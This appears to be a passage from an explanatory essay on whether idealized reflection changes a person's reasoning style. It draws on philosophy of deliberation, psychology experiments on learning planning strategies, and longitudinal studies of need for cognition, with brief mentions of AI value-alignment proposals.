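# Does Reflection Change the Way a Person Reasons?

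## What would it mean for reflection to change a person's reasoning style?

Idealized deliberation is the reflection a person would carry out with more time, information and ability than they have. Many philosophers, and some people who work on AI, think its result shows what the person should value. The idea grows out of how people ordinarily talk about regret. Someone who regrets a choice often says they would have chosen differently if they had thought about it properly, and the result of idealized deliberation is what they would have concluded if they had kept thinking properly for as long as they needed.

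Nobody can carry out such a deliberation, so anyone who wants the result has to predict it. People want it for different reasons. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines and partly doubts the ambitious view that a thing is valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. If that view is right, predicting the deliberation is the same task as finding out what matters. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes a more cautious use, in which a person who distrusts their present moral hunches can defer to the values they would hold if perfectly wise and informed. Decision analysts, who advise people on hard choices, have a practical use for the result. Cailloux and Meinard (2018), in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, want advice to rest on whatever the client would find well grounded after considering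 all the relevant arguments. Some proposals for AI use the result as a target. *Indirect decision theory* scores a possible world by how good the proposal's writer would judge it after idealized reflection, and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), from 2004, would have an advanced AI act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown further.

In *Predicting Slow Judgments*, Evans describes a modest version of the prediction task. Alice hears a politician's claim that he cut the size of his state's government, and she judges it after about five days of research. The forecaster has to predict her verdict from the claim without waiting the five days, and has few such verdicts to learn from. The task treats Alice only as a source of verdicts, which is probably harmless for five days of research on state government. Over a much longer deliberation on a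 moral question, she might become a different sort of reasoner.

### Four things that can change

In a hypothetical case, Judith eats fish most weeks and begins to wonder whether she should. At first she thinks that fish feel very little and that whatever they do feel hardly matters. A year later, after much reading and some arguments with her brother, she has stopped eating fish. Several different changes could explain her decision.

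She may have changed a factual belief. If she learned that fish respond to injury much as mammals do, she could stop eating them without any change in what she cares about. Carlsmith gives the example of Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a simple robot with no inner life. This is more or less the only one of his eight cases of reflection seeming to correct somebody that involves just a factual mistake. In the others, people picture the stakes more vividly, notice that they backed a cause mainly to impress a friend, or find that three of their convictions are inconsistent when taken together.

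Judith's values may have changed, so that she now cares about the suffering of fish for its own sake. In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) sorts such changes into replacing an old value, adding a new one and refining an existing one, and requires in each case that the person could have ended up with different values. If Judith would have come to care about fish whatever she read, one could say that she had the concern all along and reflection only brought it out. A similar test will matter for reasoning style.

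Her reasoning ability may have improved. Perhaps she learned to handle probabilities and can now work out what a small chance of suffering adds up to over a lifetime of eating fish. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) separate capacities such as working memory from thinking dispositions, such as the tendency to collect information before making up one's mind or to match the strength of an opinion to the strength of the evidence. The contrast is roughly between what people can do and what they usually do. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* applies the same contrast to psychological measurement in general, where ability scores are meant to capture a person's maximum performance and personality scores what is typical of them.

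That leaves reasoning style, a person's lasting tendencies in reaching conclusions, such as how much they trust intuition, demand consistency or doubt arguments. Judith feels that fish hardly matter morally, and at the start she takes this feeling as proof that any argument to the contrary must be flawed. By the end, she thinks the feeling needs explaining. She could have the same facts, concern for suffering and skill as before, and still reach a different conclusion.

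An example from Flores (2021), *Epistemic Styles*, answers the possible objection that Judith has only gained a new belief or stopped making a mistake. Two people hold the same beliefs about their chances of success and then get the same bad news. The gritty one needs a lot of it before losing hope, while the defeatist loses hope at the first setback. Neither has to be making a mistake. Flores allows that the difference may ultimately reduce to beliefs about how to handle evidence, but someone who predicted their reactions only from their beliefs about their chances would still be wrong about one of them.

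These four categories overlap, however. Flores treats how much a person prefers gaining truths to avoiding errors as part of their reasoning style, but that preference is also a kind of value. Carlsmith describes human beliefs, values, heuristics and cognitive procedures as a "jumbled, interconnected mess". The four-way split is useful for asking what changed in Judith, but we shouldn't expect her mind to divide neatly into the same four parts.

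### Three grades of change in style

Suppose that it was Judith's style that changed. This could still mean three things of very different weight.

The smallest change is using a different method on one occasion. Judith's brother makes her write out the arguments on both sides, but the following week she chooses her daughter's school on gut feeling, as she always would have. People switch methods like this constantly. Flores cites findings that a good mood makes people more exploratory and a bad one more critical, and notes that the same person treats evidence differently in a philosophy seminar and in a bar. Flores counts these as changes of style because, on that account, people can adopt and drop styles. They would not count if a style had to be lasting. *How Similar Are Students’ Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* describes a theory in which a trait is the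 whole distribution of a person's momentary states. On that theory, one careful afternoon adds a single state and may well leave Judith's overall distribution unchanged.

A person acquires a lasting new tendency when the spread itself moves. Judith now writes out the arguments most of the time, for schools as well as for fish. *Effects of Reflective Processes on Social–Emotional Trait Development in Adulthood* (Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues, 2025) draws on a theory of how single occasions could add up to such a change. In this theory, a situation raises expectations, the person behaves in some way, and they and others react. Repeatedly behaving out of character, with good results, gradually shifts the trait, especially if the person reflects on those episodes. The evidence is mixed. Among 615 adults followed over six months, how often people compared themselves with others or with their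 own past predicted changes in their self-rated emotional stability, but not in their self-rated extraversion. Neither trait is a reasoning style, so the study offers a possible mechanism but doesn't show whether it applies to reasoning.

The deepest grade of change is adopting a new standard of what counts as good reasoning. Judith now not only questions her gut feelings but thinks people ought to, and that she reasoned badly before. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, treats a person's standards as a function from bodies of evidence to states of belief, which the person trusts to lead to truths. Two people with different reasonable standards can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Callahan, in *Epistemic Existentialism*, applies this within a single life, so that what it is rational for someone to believe on given evidence can change as her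 commitments change.

*Arbitrary switching and concern for truth* (Dandelet, 2023) questions whether people have standards of this kind. It uses the example of Jane and Elizabeth from *Pride and Prejudice*, who have the same evidence about Mr. Darcy. Elizabeth, who cares more about gaining true beliefs, concludes that he wronged Mr. Wickham on purpose, while Jane, who cares more about avoiding false ones, waits for more evidence. The usual account says that each is following her own standard. Dandelet argues that this account raises questions about what a standard is, and that these questions have no satisfying answers. Dandelet prefers to say that a person who cares about truth deliberates in a way that excludes the practical benefits of holding a belief. If that is right, Judith has still changed, but the change needs a more modest description, perhaps as a change in which moves in an argument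 she is prepared to defend.

A person can also gain a new tendency without a new standard, or a new standard without a new tendency. Judith might decide that unexplained gut feelings carry no weight and still obey hers for years, or she might start doubting everything and regard it as a bad habit. The difference matters for prediction because a new tendency shapes how she handles the next argument she meets, while a new standard may also lead her to reconsider conclusions she had already settled.

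### A style that moves

A forecaster who treats Judith's style as a fixed input measures it once, at the start, and holds it constant through the deliberation. A questionnaire score would do. The alternative is to treat it as an evolving state, a feature that the deliberation itself changes and that then affects the later deliberation. That takes an updating rule, which gives Judith's next state, style included, from her present state and whatever she meets next. In symbols:

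*s*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*s*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is everything relevant about Judith at step *t* (beliefs, values, ability and style), *x*ₜ is the argument or experience she meets at that step, and *U* is the rule. Applying the rule repeatedly produces a trajectory, the sequence of states that the deliberation passes through. Psychologists have built models of this form for other kinds of change. *Personality development in psychotherapy* uses coupled nonlinear difference equations, in which each quantity's next value depends on the current values of several quantities, on the grounds that a theory of therapy should explain the process as well as the outcome.

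Treating a person's reasoning style as a fixed input can lead to wrong predictions, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an argument must reach strength 6 on a scale of 10 before Judith will give up a gut conviction, and the best argument against eating fish has strength 5. Suppose also that reading a history book about people who were confident of moral convictions that now look appalling permanently lowers her bar to 4. If she meets the argument first, she rejects it and doesn't reconsider it after reading the book. If she reads the book first, the argument convinces her. A forecaster who measured her bar once, at 6, would predict that she keeps eating fish in either case, and would be wrong if she read the book first. This is called path dependence, which means that where a person ends up depends on the order in which they meet arguments and experiences.

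If Judith goes back over every argument at the end, her bar stands at 4 in both cases and the order no longer matters. An idealized deliberation would presumably include such a step. But it won't help if her style determines what she reads, since a Judith who has dismissed the argument may never open the book.

Cailloux and Meinard formalize something close to this. They use "perspective" to mean everything that determines how a person would react to arguments, including their mood and the arguments they already have in mind. A new argument can move the person into a different perspective. For example, someone who thinks a second argument defeats a first may stop thinking so after hearing a third that undermines the second. Cailloux and Meinard therefore distinguish what a person thinks in at least one perspective from what they think in all of them, and are interested in the latter as a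 basis for advice. A perspective is broader than a reasoning style and can shift simply because the person has heard one more argument, so the framework allows for changes in style but gives no evidence that they happen.

One could object that Judith's real style is the rule *U*, which never changes. We can define style that way, but doing so doesn't help the forecaster, who would then have to know how Judith would respond to every argument in every state she might reach. No questionnaire she fills in at the start comes close to recording that.

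### The argument for following every step

Put together, these ideas yield an argument with four premises:

1. A person's reasoning style changes during reflection.
2. How it changes depends on what the person thinks about.
3. The change affects the conclusion the person reaches.
4. No shortcut gives the result, a shortcut being a way to compute where a deliberation ends without computing every step.

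Therefore, predicting the conclusion requires simulating the whole trajectory.

The first premise is empirical. It has to refer to lasting tendencies or new standards, because one-off changes of method are so common that they would make it trivially true. Psychologists can follow people for months or decades, but their findings may be a poor guide to the deliberations Carlsmith considers, in which ten copies of a person think for a thousand years.

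The second premise is also empirical, and easy to overlook. If everyone who reflected for a year became somewhat more skeptical, whatever the subject, their reasoning style would change, but the forecaster could account for this by adding the expected drift to the starting score. Something like Ammann's test for values applies here. The change is a problem for the forecaster only if it could have gone differently depending on what the person encountered.

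The third premise is also empirical, and it is probably true for some questions and false for others. If an argument would convince Judith whether her bar was at 6 or at 4, moving the bar between them doesn't change her response to that argument. The more of her judgments stay the same across all the perspectives she might take, the less her changes in reasoning style affect the forecast.

The fourth premise differs from the first three because it is both mathematical and empirical. Whether a given updating rule has a shortcut is a question for mathematics and computer science, but which rule a person follows is an empirical question. The first three premises do not imply the fourth. For example, a savings account is an evolving state, since each year's interest depends on the previous year's balance, but a one-line formula gives the balance after thirty years. People tend to support the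 premise with a judgment about brains. *New metaethical AI summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley*, which presents a design for computing a person's values, reports giving up an earlier plan to extract the person's criteria for decisions and operate on them directly. The designer now thinks the brain is so messy that the only option is to simulate many continuations of the person and aggregate them. This is an informed guess by someone who tried the other approach, but it is far from a proof.

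Refuting the first premise would not guarantee an easy forecast either. Even if a person's reasoning style never changed, their reasoning could be too complex for anyone to predict its result without working through each step. The conclusion is also about forecasts that are right every time. A forecaster who only needed to be right about Judith nine times in ten might need to do much less work.

If the conclusion holds, the most obvious consequence is that predicting where reflection leads would take a lot of computation. A thousand years of thought would have to be simulated in full. Path dependence adds to the computation, because each order of arguments needs a separate run and twenty arguments can come in more than two quintillion orders. Sampling some of them would show how far the end points scatter, but would take many runs instead of one. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who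 hopes to act on the result. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, offered what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal for an AI that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. The approach defines the goal through a person's hypothetical reflection, so an AI pursuing it needs some idea of where that reflection ends. People deciding whom to trust with decisions have the same need. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, favors handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values shift as they reflect, and anyone weighing that proposal would like to know beforehand where the shifts lead.

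The other consequence is moral. A simulation detailed enough to reproduce every change in how Judith thinks might reproduce Judith herself. If it did, running it would risk mind crime, which is moral harm done inside a computation, such as harm to a conscious model of a person. A forecaster with a shortcut that avoids this simulation could learn what she would conclude about fish without putting anyone through the year of doubt.

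## How can thinking about a problem change the way a person thinks?

We haven't yet said what the updating rule *U* might be. To judge whether Judith's reasoning style would change over a long deliberation, we need some idea of the rule and of how a month of thinking about fish could change the way she handles the next question. Psychologists have worked out parts of this in detail, though mostly by watching people play games for points. Judith might learn from how her decisions turn out, review her own method, notice that her intuitions contradict each other, or become more set in her existing habits of reasoning.

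### Learning from results

For most decisions, Judith has several methods to choose from. She can go with her gut, ask her brother or spend an evening writing out arguments. Fully comparing the advantages and drawbacks of each method first would usually take longer than using the most careful one. She would also need a method for making the comparison, and another for choosing that method. *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) explains that these problems led researchers to prefer simpler models, in which people just learn from experience which method tends to work.

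Lieder and Griffiths keep the comparison but make it cheap. In their model, a person looks at easily noticed features of a problem, such as the number of options or the size of the stakes, and predicts from them how good a result each method will bring and how long it will take. The value of using method *m* on problem *p* is then

*V*(*m*, *p*) = E[reward | *m*, *p*] − *γ* × E[time | *m*, *p*]

where E stands for the expected amount and *γ* is what a unit of time is worth to the person, which they estimate from how fast they have been earning rewards. Each expected amount is a weighted sum of the problem's features, and each method has its own weights.

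If people always used the method with the highest estimate, they might never retry one that went badly the first time. So the model adds some randomness through Thompson sampling. For each method, the person draws a set of weights at random from the range that their experience leaves plausible, drawing likelier values more often. They compute *V* from those weights and use the method with the highest result. Methods they have rarely tried have a wide range of plausible values, so they sometimes choose these. Afterwards, they note the reward and the time taken, and revise the weights for the method they used by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

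Suppose Judith is choosing a school for her daughter. She expects going with her gut to get her a result worth 5 points in almost no time. She expects writing out the arguments to get her 7, but it takes an hour, which is worth 3 points to her, leaving 4. So she goes with her gut. However, she has rarely written out arguments, so the 7 is little more than a guess. Sometimes she will guess 9 instead, which leaves 6, and she will try it. If it goes well, her estimate rises and she does it more often. Anyone who watched her over the year would say she had become a more careful thinker, though her rule for choosing a method is the same and only her estimates have changed.

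The model implies that people who think too much for their circumstances will learn to think less. Lieder and Griffiths tested this on 100 people, who had three four-minute blocks to win as many points as they could from a series of gambles. In each problem they could click to see what the gambles might pay, choose one without looking, or skip to the next problem. The experiment was designed so that looking wasted time. In a quarter of the problems every outcome paid about 1,000 points, so any choice would do. In another quarter every outcome lost about 1,000 points, so skipping was best. In the remaining half a careful player could find a good gamble, but would have earned more by moving on. Participants saw how their choices turned out only in the middle block. The share of problems in which they looked at any payoff fell from 37% in the first block to 19% in the last. They earned points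 faster, and their average reward per decision did not change significantly.

Lieder and Griffiths ran another experiment to check whether participants were just getting bored. At first, small gambles weren't worth any thought, but then they became the only way to win points. Boredom wouldn't produce the pattern in the results. After the change, the 144 participants in the analysis slowed down from about 13 decisions a minute to about 8. They also looked up more payoffs on the small gambles, 6.4 per problem instead of 5, and slightly fewer on gambles that could only lose.

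So results can change a person's style in either direction, which supports the premise that the change depends on what the person thinks about. Judith should become more careful after a year of decisions where care improves the results, and quicker after a year of decisions where it doesn't.

Because the estimates are tied to features of problems, the model predicts that learning will carry over to new problems with similar features. In a third experiment, Lieder and Griffiths had people practice two procedures for sorting lists of up to 32 numbers and then choose between them for lists of up to 64. One procedure was better for long lists in nearly reverse order, and the other for lists already close to sorted. Of the participants, 83% favored each procedure where it was faster, so they had learned more than which procedure was better on average. But this was transfer from sorting to more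 sorting, in under half an hour, so the new tendency seems narrow.

The standard of good reasoning stays the same, since participants want more points for their time at both the start and the end.

### Reviewing one's own method

Judith could learn all of this without thinking about how she thinks, but she could also stop after a decision and ask how she reached it. Becker, Wirzberger and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic metacognitive reflection helps people discover far-sighted decision strategies*, tested whether this kind of reflection helps. They recruited 265 people online and analyzed the data of 257. Each participant played 21 rounds of a game in which they moved a spider across a web to one of 18 end points, collecting the gains and losses hidden along the way. Before moving, they could pay $1 of game money to reveal the gain or loss at any point. The amounts varied little near the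 start and a great deal at the far end, so looking at the end points first and planning backwards was a good strategy.

People have to click to learn anything in the game, so their clicks show how they plan. The researchers used a program to compare each person's clicks with 89 possible strategies and infer the most likely one. On simulated players, whose strategies were known, this method identified the exact strategy 76% to 88% of the time.

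After every third round except the last, the 128 people in the reflection group saw their recent average scores and answered nine questions in writing. They described how many clicks they had made, where, and with what strategy. They rated how well the strategy was working, explained why, and wrote a tip for a newcomer. Then they planned the number, location, and strategy of their next clicks. In the control group, 65 people also saw their scores but wrote about things like their favorite food or book, and 64 just kept playing. The two subgroups did about equally well, so the researchers pooled them as planned.

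The reflection group made no plan in 23% of rounds, compared with 37% for the control group. They used far-sighted strategies in 60% of rounds, compared with 54%, and switched strategies more often (2.5 times, compared with 1.8). Because scores in the game depend heavily on luck, Becker and colleagues also rated each strategy by what it would earn on average. On that measure, the reflection group averaged 24.5 points and the control group 20.9, a modest gain given that the best strategy earns about 43. Almost all the extra learning came in the three rounds after the first set of questions, when the reflection group improved by 2.9 points a round and the control group by 0.9. After that, both groups improved at the same slow pace.

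People who had planned badly in the first three rounds gained the most. Participants had also filled in the need for cognition scale, which measures how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. Becker and colleagues found no sign that people who enjoy thinking gained more from reflection, although one would expect them to. This suggests that a questionnaire may not help predict how Judith will develop, though watching her make a few decisions might.

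The experiment did not test transfer to other tasks. Participants reflected on one artificial game and then played more of it in the same sitting, so nobody knows whether they became better at planning anything else, such as a holiday. Becker and colleagues call this their main limitation. The questions may also have given participants a hint, since asking how many clicks they made, and where, suggests that the number and place of clicks matter. When Judith deliberates about fish, nobody can give her a similar hint about which parts of her thinking to look at.

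Over a long deliberation she might also arrive at ways of reasoning she has never used before. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (He and Lieder, 2025) studied how that happens, using a version of the spider game whose best strategy is so unusual that nobody would know it in advance. To follow it, the player checks the points next to the start until one shows a gain, then pays a high fee to look at one of the two end points on that branch, and goes to the other if the first is bad. Of 349 participants, fewer than 1% used this strategy in the first round and about 29% in the last of 120 rounds.

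He and Lieder then compared several models of how each person had learned. For about 61% of participants, the best model was one where people adjust their planning a little after every round, doing more of whatever went well. For 39%, it was a model of mental habit, where people repeat the planning steps they have often taken before, whether or not those steps helped. A version of Lieder and Griffiths's model was best for almost nobody, but He and Lieder had restricted it to a list of 79 known strategies that didn't include the best strategy.

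Among the 121 participants whom the habit model fitted best, 21 learned in a jump. They paid to look at everything early on, saw how the game worked and switched to the best strategy. They may not have been acting out of habit, since someone who finds the right method and sticks to it looks much the same. None of the models produces such jumps, and all of them discovered the strategy more slowly than people did. *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* (He and Lieder, 2025) used the same data and added further kinds of learning to the models, such as an inner reward for turning up useful information, but the gap between models and people remained. The study also found large differences between people, and those who seemed to reward themselves in this way scored higher.

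This matters for prediction because it suggests that people differ in *U* as well as in their current style of reasoning. Two people could reason alike today, have the same experiences and still end up reasoning differently if one learns from results and the other from repetition.

These experiments show people developing new tendencies within a single game. Reviewing one's method could plausibly change more than that, because a tip for a newcomer is already a small claim about how people ought to plan. But the game determined what counted as planning well, so participants had no occasion to revise that standard.

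### Catching one's intuitions out

Judith's brother asks whether a fishing crew does wrong by leaving its catch to suffocate when a quick kill would take ten minutes. She says yes. A week later he asks whether a crew may save ten minutes by letting its catch die in the air, and she says that seems fine. The two questions describe the same act. By comparing them, she learns that at least one of her answers was wrong and that her intuition produced both, even without seeing any outcome.

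Suppose Judith starts out 80% sure that her moral intuitions are reliable. Suppose also that rewording a question flips a person's answer 10% of the time if their intuitions are reliable and 50% of the time if they are unreliable. Of 100 people in her position, 80 have reliable intuitions, and 8 of them flip. The other 20 have unreliable intuitions, and 10 of them flip. Of the 18 people who flip, 8 have reliable intuitions, so one flip should lower Judith's confidence to about 44%. If she flips again on another question, the same calculation lowers it to about 14%.

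Each flip divides the odds that her intuitions are reliable by 5, and each answer that stays the same after rewording multiplies them by 1.8, so it takes three steady answers to make up for one flip. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If unreliable intuitions flipped only 20% of the time, the first flip would lower her confidence from 80% to just 67%. The calculation also assumes that the flips are independent. If she was exhausted on both evenings, the second flip is much weaker evidence.

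Three steady answers and one flip leave Judith at about 82% confidence, whatever order they come in. But if she stops consulting her intuitions once her confidence drops below 50%, the order matters. When the flip comes first, she falls to 44%, stops, and never sees the three steady answers that would have restored her trust. So even a perfectly calculated change in self-trust can become path dependent if a person's trust determines what evidence they collect next.

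Rewording a question also can't expose an intuition that is wrong in the same way every time. If Judith had grown up with a firm prejudice and applied it to every version of the question, she would pass each test, and the first pass alone would raise her confidence to 88%.

So far she has only changed a belief about herself. She changes her style of reasoning if she gives her intuitions less weight in the next argument, and she adopts a new standard if she concludes that nobody should rest a moral view on a feeling that shifts with the wording. She might do neither. In *Bounded Reflectivism and Epistemic Identity*, Byrd (2022) quotes the observation that even postdoctoral physicists, who know better, still experience the illusions of naive physics.

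The calculation describes what a consistent reasoner would do, and real people may be worse at examining themselves. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith, whom Byrd discusses, holds that reflection largely gives people the illusion that they have screened their beliefs. Judith could easily fail to notice that she had answered the same question twice, or she could notice, think it over, and decide that the two questions were different.

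### Digging in

If she does that, reflection has left her more confident in her intuitions than the evidence warrants. Byrd offers a model of when this happens. An answer comes to mind, and the person accepts it unless something prompts them to reflect, such as a new question, high stakes or a sense that the answer isn't right. They then look for alternatives. If they consider only one option, they tend to reflect by finding reasons for it. If they consider several, they compare them and may change their answer.

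Treating certain beliefs as part of who one is, which Byrd calls epistemic identity, can affect any of these steps. If Judith comes from a proud fishing family, some options may never occur to her, and she may judge other options harshly. Over time, her loyalties also influence whom she listens to and what she remembers, so even when she tries to be fair, she may be working from lopsided evidence.

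The findings that Byrd collects are mixed. In one experiment, people were more likely to call a reasoning test valid if they heard that their own political side did well on it, and this bias was larger among people who scored as more reflective. In other studies, more reflective people were better at spotting fake news, even when the headlines flattered their party. When people reconsidered their first judgments of news stories, they got better at telling true from false but still favored stories that suited their side. Byrd concludes that the value of reflection depends on what people use it for.

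Most of this evidence compares people who score high and low on reflection tests, which doesn't show what further reflection does to any one of them. It also concerns people's conclusions, and someone can defend the same belief for decades while completely changing how they defend it. To conclude that loyalty entrenches a *style* of reasoning, we have to assume that people are also loyal to ways of reasoning. That seems plausible, and such loyalty can encourage careful thought. For example, Byrd suggests that two colleagues stuck in a political argument ask what they should think about it as scientists, which appeals to an identity that comes with standards of evidence.

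Habit can fix a person's style more directly, and a toy example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose Judith has settled one moral question by gut feeling and one by written argument. From then on, she picks each method with a probability equal to its share of her past choices. If she uses her gut next, the chance that she uses it again rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after another such choice to 3/4. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. Over time, her share of gut decisions settles at some value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. Two people who started identical could end up with opposite styles, even though neither has learned which method is better.

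Now suppose Judith has already settled a hundred questions, ninety of them by gut. The same process will almost certainly keep the share she settles by gut within ten percentage points of 90% forever. Habit can therefore make a person's reasoning style go from very hard to predict in youth to very easy to predict by middle age. If habit mostly drives how adults reason, a forecaster could measure Judith's style at the start and treat it as fixed with little error.

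### Where no result settles the question

Judith will probably never get a score for her view about fish, but people can partly supply the results they learn from. In *Learning planning strategies without feedback*, Srinivas, He and Lieder (2023) had 208 people play the spider game. About half played 30 rounds and saw their score after each one. The rest played 120 rounds but saw their score in only a quarter of them. Early on, people learned about as much from rounds without a score as from rounds with one. Later, only the scored rounds helped. The two groups ended up at a similar level.

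Srinivas and colleagues attribute the early gains to self-evaluation. A player who has looked at part of the web can estimate what the chosen path should earn, and can learn from that estimate as if it were a score. This works because players know they want money and can see some of it before they move. In ethics, the dispute is often about what counts as a good result. The later rounds also give reason for caution, since self-evaluation seems to have stopped helping after the easy improvements.

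It is less clear whether reviewing one's method works without feedback on results. Becker and colleagues showed people their scores before every set of questions, so we can't tell from their study what effect the questions would have had alone. People can compare their answers to reworded questions without any feedback, so this is the most promising way for moral reflection to correct a person's style of thinking. Habit and loyalty don't depend on feedback either, and they may be stronger in ethics than elsewhere because people never get a bad score that would make them stop and reconsider.

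Real moral decisions have consequences, and people judge those consequences for themselves. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, found that these judgments can change how much people rely on either kind of reasoning. UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), which announces a talk by Lieder, extends the claim to people's convictions about how they ought to decide, which would be a change of standard.

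If people judge their own past decisions, a change in their values can change how they make decisions, even when nothing new happens. Suppose that in March Judith ordered trout on gut feeling. By November she has come to care about fish, and looking back she counts that dinner and forty others as mistakes. Her gut feelings now have a much worse record than they had in March, so she may trust them less on the next question, even one about her daughter's school.

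## How much do people's thinking styles change over the years?

If Judith can lose faith in her gut feelings within a year, real people should show similar changes. Psychologists can look for these changes by retesting people after several years. They have done this hundreds of times for personality traits such as extraversion, but far less often for thinking style, and those studies mostly tested schoolchildren.

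### What the tests measure

Most of the evidence comes from the need for cognition scale, on which people rate how well various statements describe them, such as "Thinking is fun for me" in a version for children. However, enjoying mental effort is only part of a reasoning style, since someone could love thinking and use it only to defend their first impressions.

The Actively Open-Minded Thinking scale is more relevant to her case. It measures how far people favor looking for evidence against their own views and changing their minds when they find it. Many of its statements are about how people *ought* to think, so a change in someone's score might reflect a change in their standards as well as in how they tend to think. According to *Factors in the Actively Open-Minded Thinking Scale*, researchers often use it as a stand-in for reflective thinking, and high scorers reason with less bias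 on many types of tasks. Other questionnaires measure preference for intuition, or how much people trust their hunches and like to act on them. This isn't simply the reverse of need for cognition, since a person can enjoy hard problems and still choose a house on instinct.

The Cognitive Reflection Test uses questions with a tempting wrong answer instead of asking people to describe themselves. For example, if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Many people think of 100 minutes first, but the answer is 5. Stopping to check a first answer is a matter of style, but finding the right one also takes some ability. *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* (2011) reports that scores correlate substantially with cognitive ability, but also predict how well people avoid common reasoning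 errors beyond what ability predicts. Repeating the test is also a problem, because someone who remembers the trick will do better the second time without having become more reflective.

Questionnaires avoid that problem, but people may flatter themselves when answering them. Svedholm-Häkkinen (2025), in *Types of Analytic Thinkers*, looked at how the measures combine in three samples, the largest with 2,484 people. One group described themselves as open-minded and keen on thinking but did not score high on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Another group showed the opposite pattern. On outcomes such as susceptibility to misinformation, the first group, not the second, matched what psychologists expect of analytic thinkers. So the questionnaires measure something real that the test misses, and a change on one measure needn't mean a change on the others.

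A questionnaire can also miss a change, or show one that didn't happen, because people judge themselves by their own standards, which can shift. If Judith becomes stricter about what counts as open-minded, she may give herself a lower score than before, even though she now listens to her brother more carefully.

### Averages and rankings

Psychologists distinguish mean-level change, which is a shift in a group's average, from rank-order stability, which is how far people keep their places relative to one another. Researchers usually measure rank-order stability by the correlation between earlier and later scores. A correlation of 1 means the earlier scores predict the later ones perfectly, and 0 means they don't help at all.

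Suppose four people fill in a thinking questionnaire twice, ten years apart. The table shows their first scores and three possible sets of second scores.

| | First score | Everyone rises | Pairs swap places | Gaps widen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cousin | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Neighbor | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Judith | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Brother | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Correlation with first score | | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

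When everyone's score rises by a point, all four people have changed but the correlation is still perfect. A forecaster can correct for this by adding one point to each starting score. When pairs swap places, the average stays the same even though each person has moved by a point, and adding a constant wouldn't help. When the gaps widen, the average and the correlation both suggest no change, yet Judith's brother has gone up by a point and her cousin has gone down by one.

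The correlation between people's earlier and later scores also determines how accurately the later score can be predicted from the earlier one. If the correlation is *r*, the typical error is √(1 − *r*²) standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the usual measure of how far people spread around the average. Without an earlier score, the typical error is 1 standard deviation. A correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 0.44, while a correlation of 0.5, which psychologists would call moderate stability, reduces it only to 0.87.

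Part of the error comes from the questionnaire. If random noise, such as a bad night's sleep, accounts for a fifth of the variation in scores, the correlation between two rounds will be about 0.8 even if nobody has changed. Most of the studies below correct for this statistically.

### Following the same people

The youngest group changed the most. In *The Development of Need for Cognition in Elementary to Secondary Education*, Matthes, Keller and Preckel (2026) used data on 8,410 pupils from Luxembourg's school monitoring program, which surveyed them in grades 3, 5, 7 and 9, or from about age 8 to 15. Average need for cognition fell by 0.33 standard deviations in the first two years, 0.59 in the next two and 0.23 in the last two. The pupils' rankings relative to one another also changed a great deal. Even after correction for noise, scores two years apart had a correlation of only 0.24 to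 0.30. Over all six years the correlation was 0.085, so a child's score in third grade barely predicts their score in ninth.

Some of this probably reflects a change in how children rate themselves. Young children tend to be optimistic about their abilities and become more realistic as they get older. The pupils who started highest fell the most, which also happens when extreme scores are partly luck. Between grades 5 and 7, the survey switched from pictures of shaking and nodding heads to written answers, although Matthes and colleagues checked that the questions still worked in the same way. Only 1,969 pupils took part all four times, and the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically.

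*Becoming a “Hungry Mind”* (Lavrijsen, Aerts and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,409 adolescents in Flanders from age 12 and found much more stability. Need for cognition in grade 7 correlated 0.50 with need for cognition in grade 11. In the same sample, the correlation averaged 0.51 for the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality, and was 0.38 for enjoyment of schoolwork. Need for cognition was therefore closer in stability to a personality trait than to a feeling about school.

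Lavrijsen and colleagues also grouped the pupils by the path their scores took through grade 12. About 61% started in the middle and stayed there, 18% started high and slipped a little, and 20% started low and rose a little towards the end. No group caught up with another. However, the sample shrank to 1,567 by grade 11 and 988 by grade 12, partly because whole schools left the study. Pupils who left by grade 8 had started with noticeably lower need for cognition than those who stayed to the end, so the later results are weaker evidence about adolescents who dislike thinking.

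It isn't clear why the two countries differ so much. In Luxembourg, the correlation over the four years from grade 5 to grade 9 was 0.19. The Luxembourg pupils answered five questions instead of fourteen, but Matthes and colleagues compared the short and long versions in grades 7 and 9 and found almost the same stability. They suggest that frequent reshuffling of classes may have contributed, by changing the pupils' surroundings and the classmates they compared themselves with. If so, some of the stability elsewhere comes from people's surroundings rather than from the people themselves. But the Luxembourg pupils were also somewhat younger, and two school systems are too few to tell which explanation is right.

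The decline seems to end in the mid-teens. *A Theoretical Framework for the Development of Need for Cognition* (Aerts, Lavrijsen and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that followed students from the start of 11th grade into 13th and found a small rise in the average, with a correlation of 0.59.

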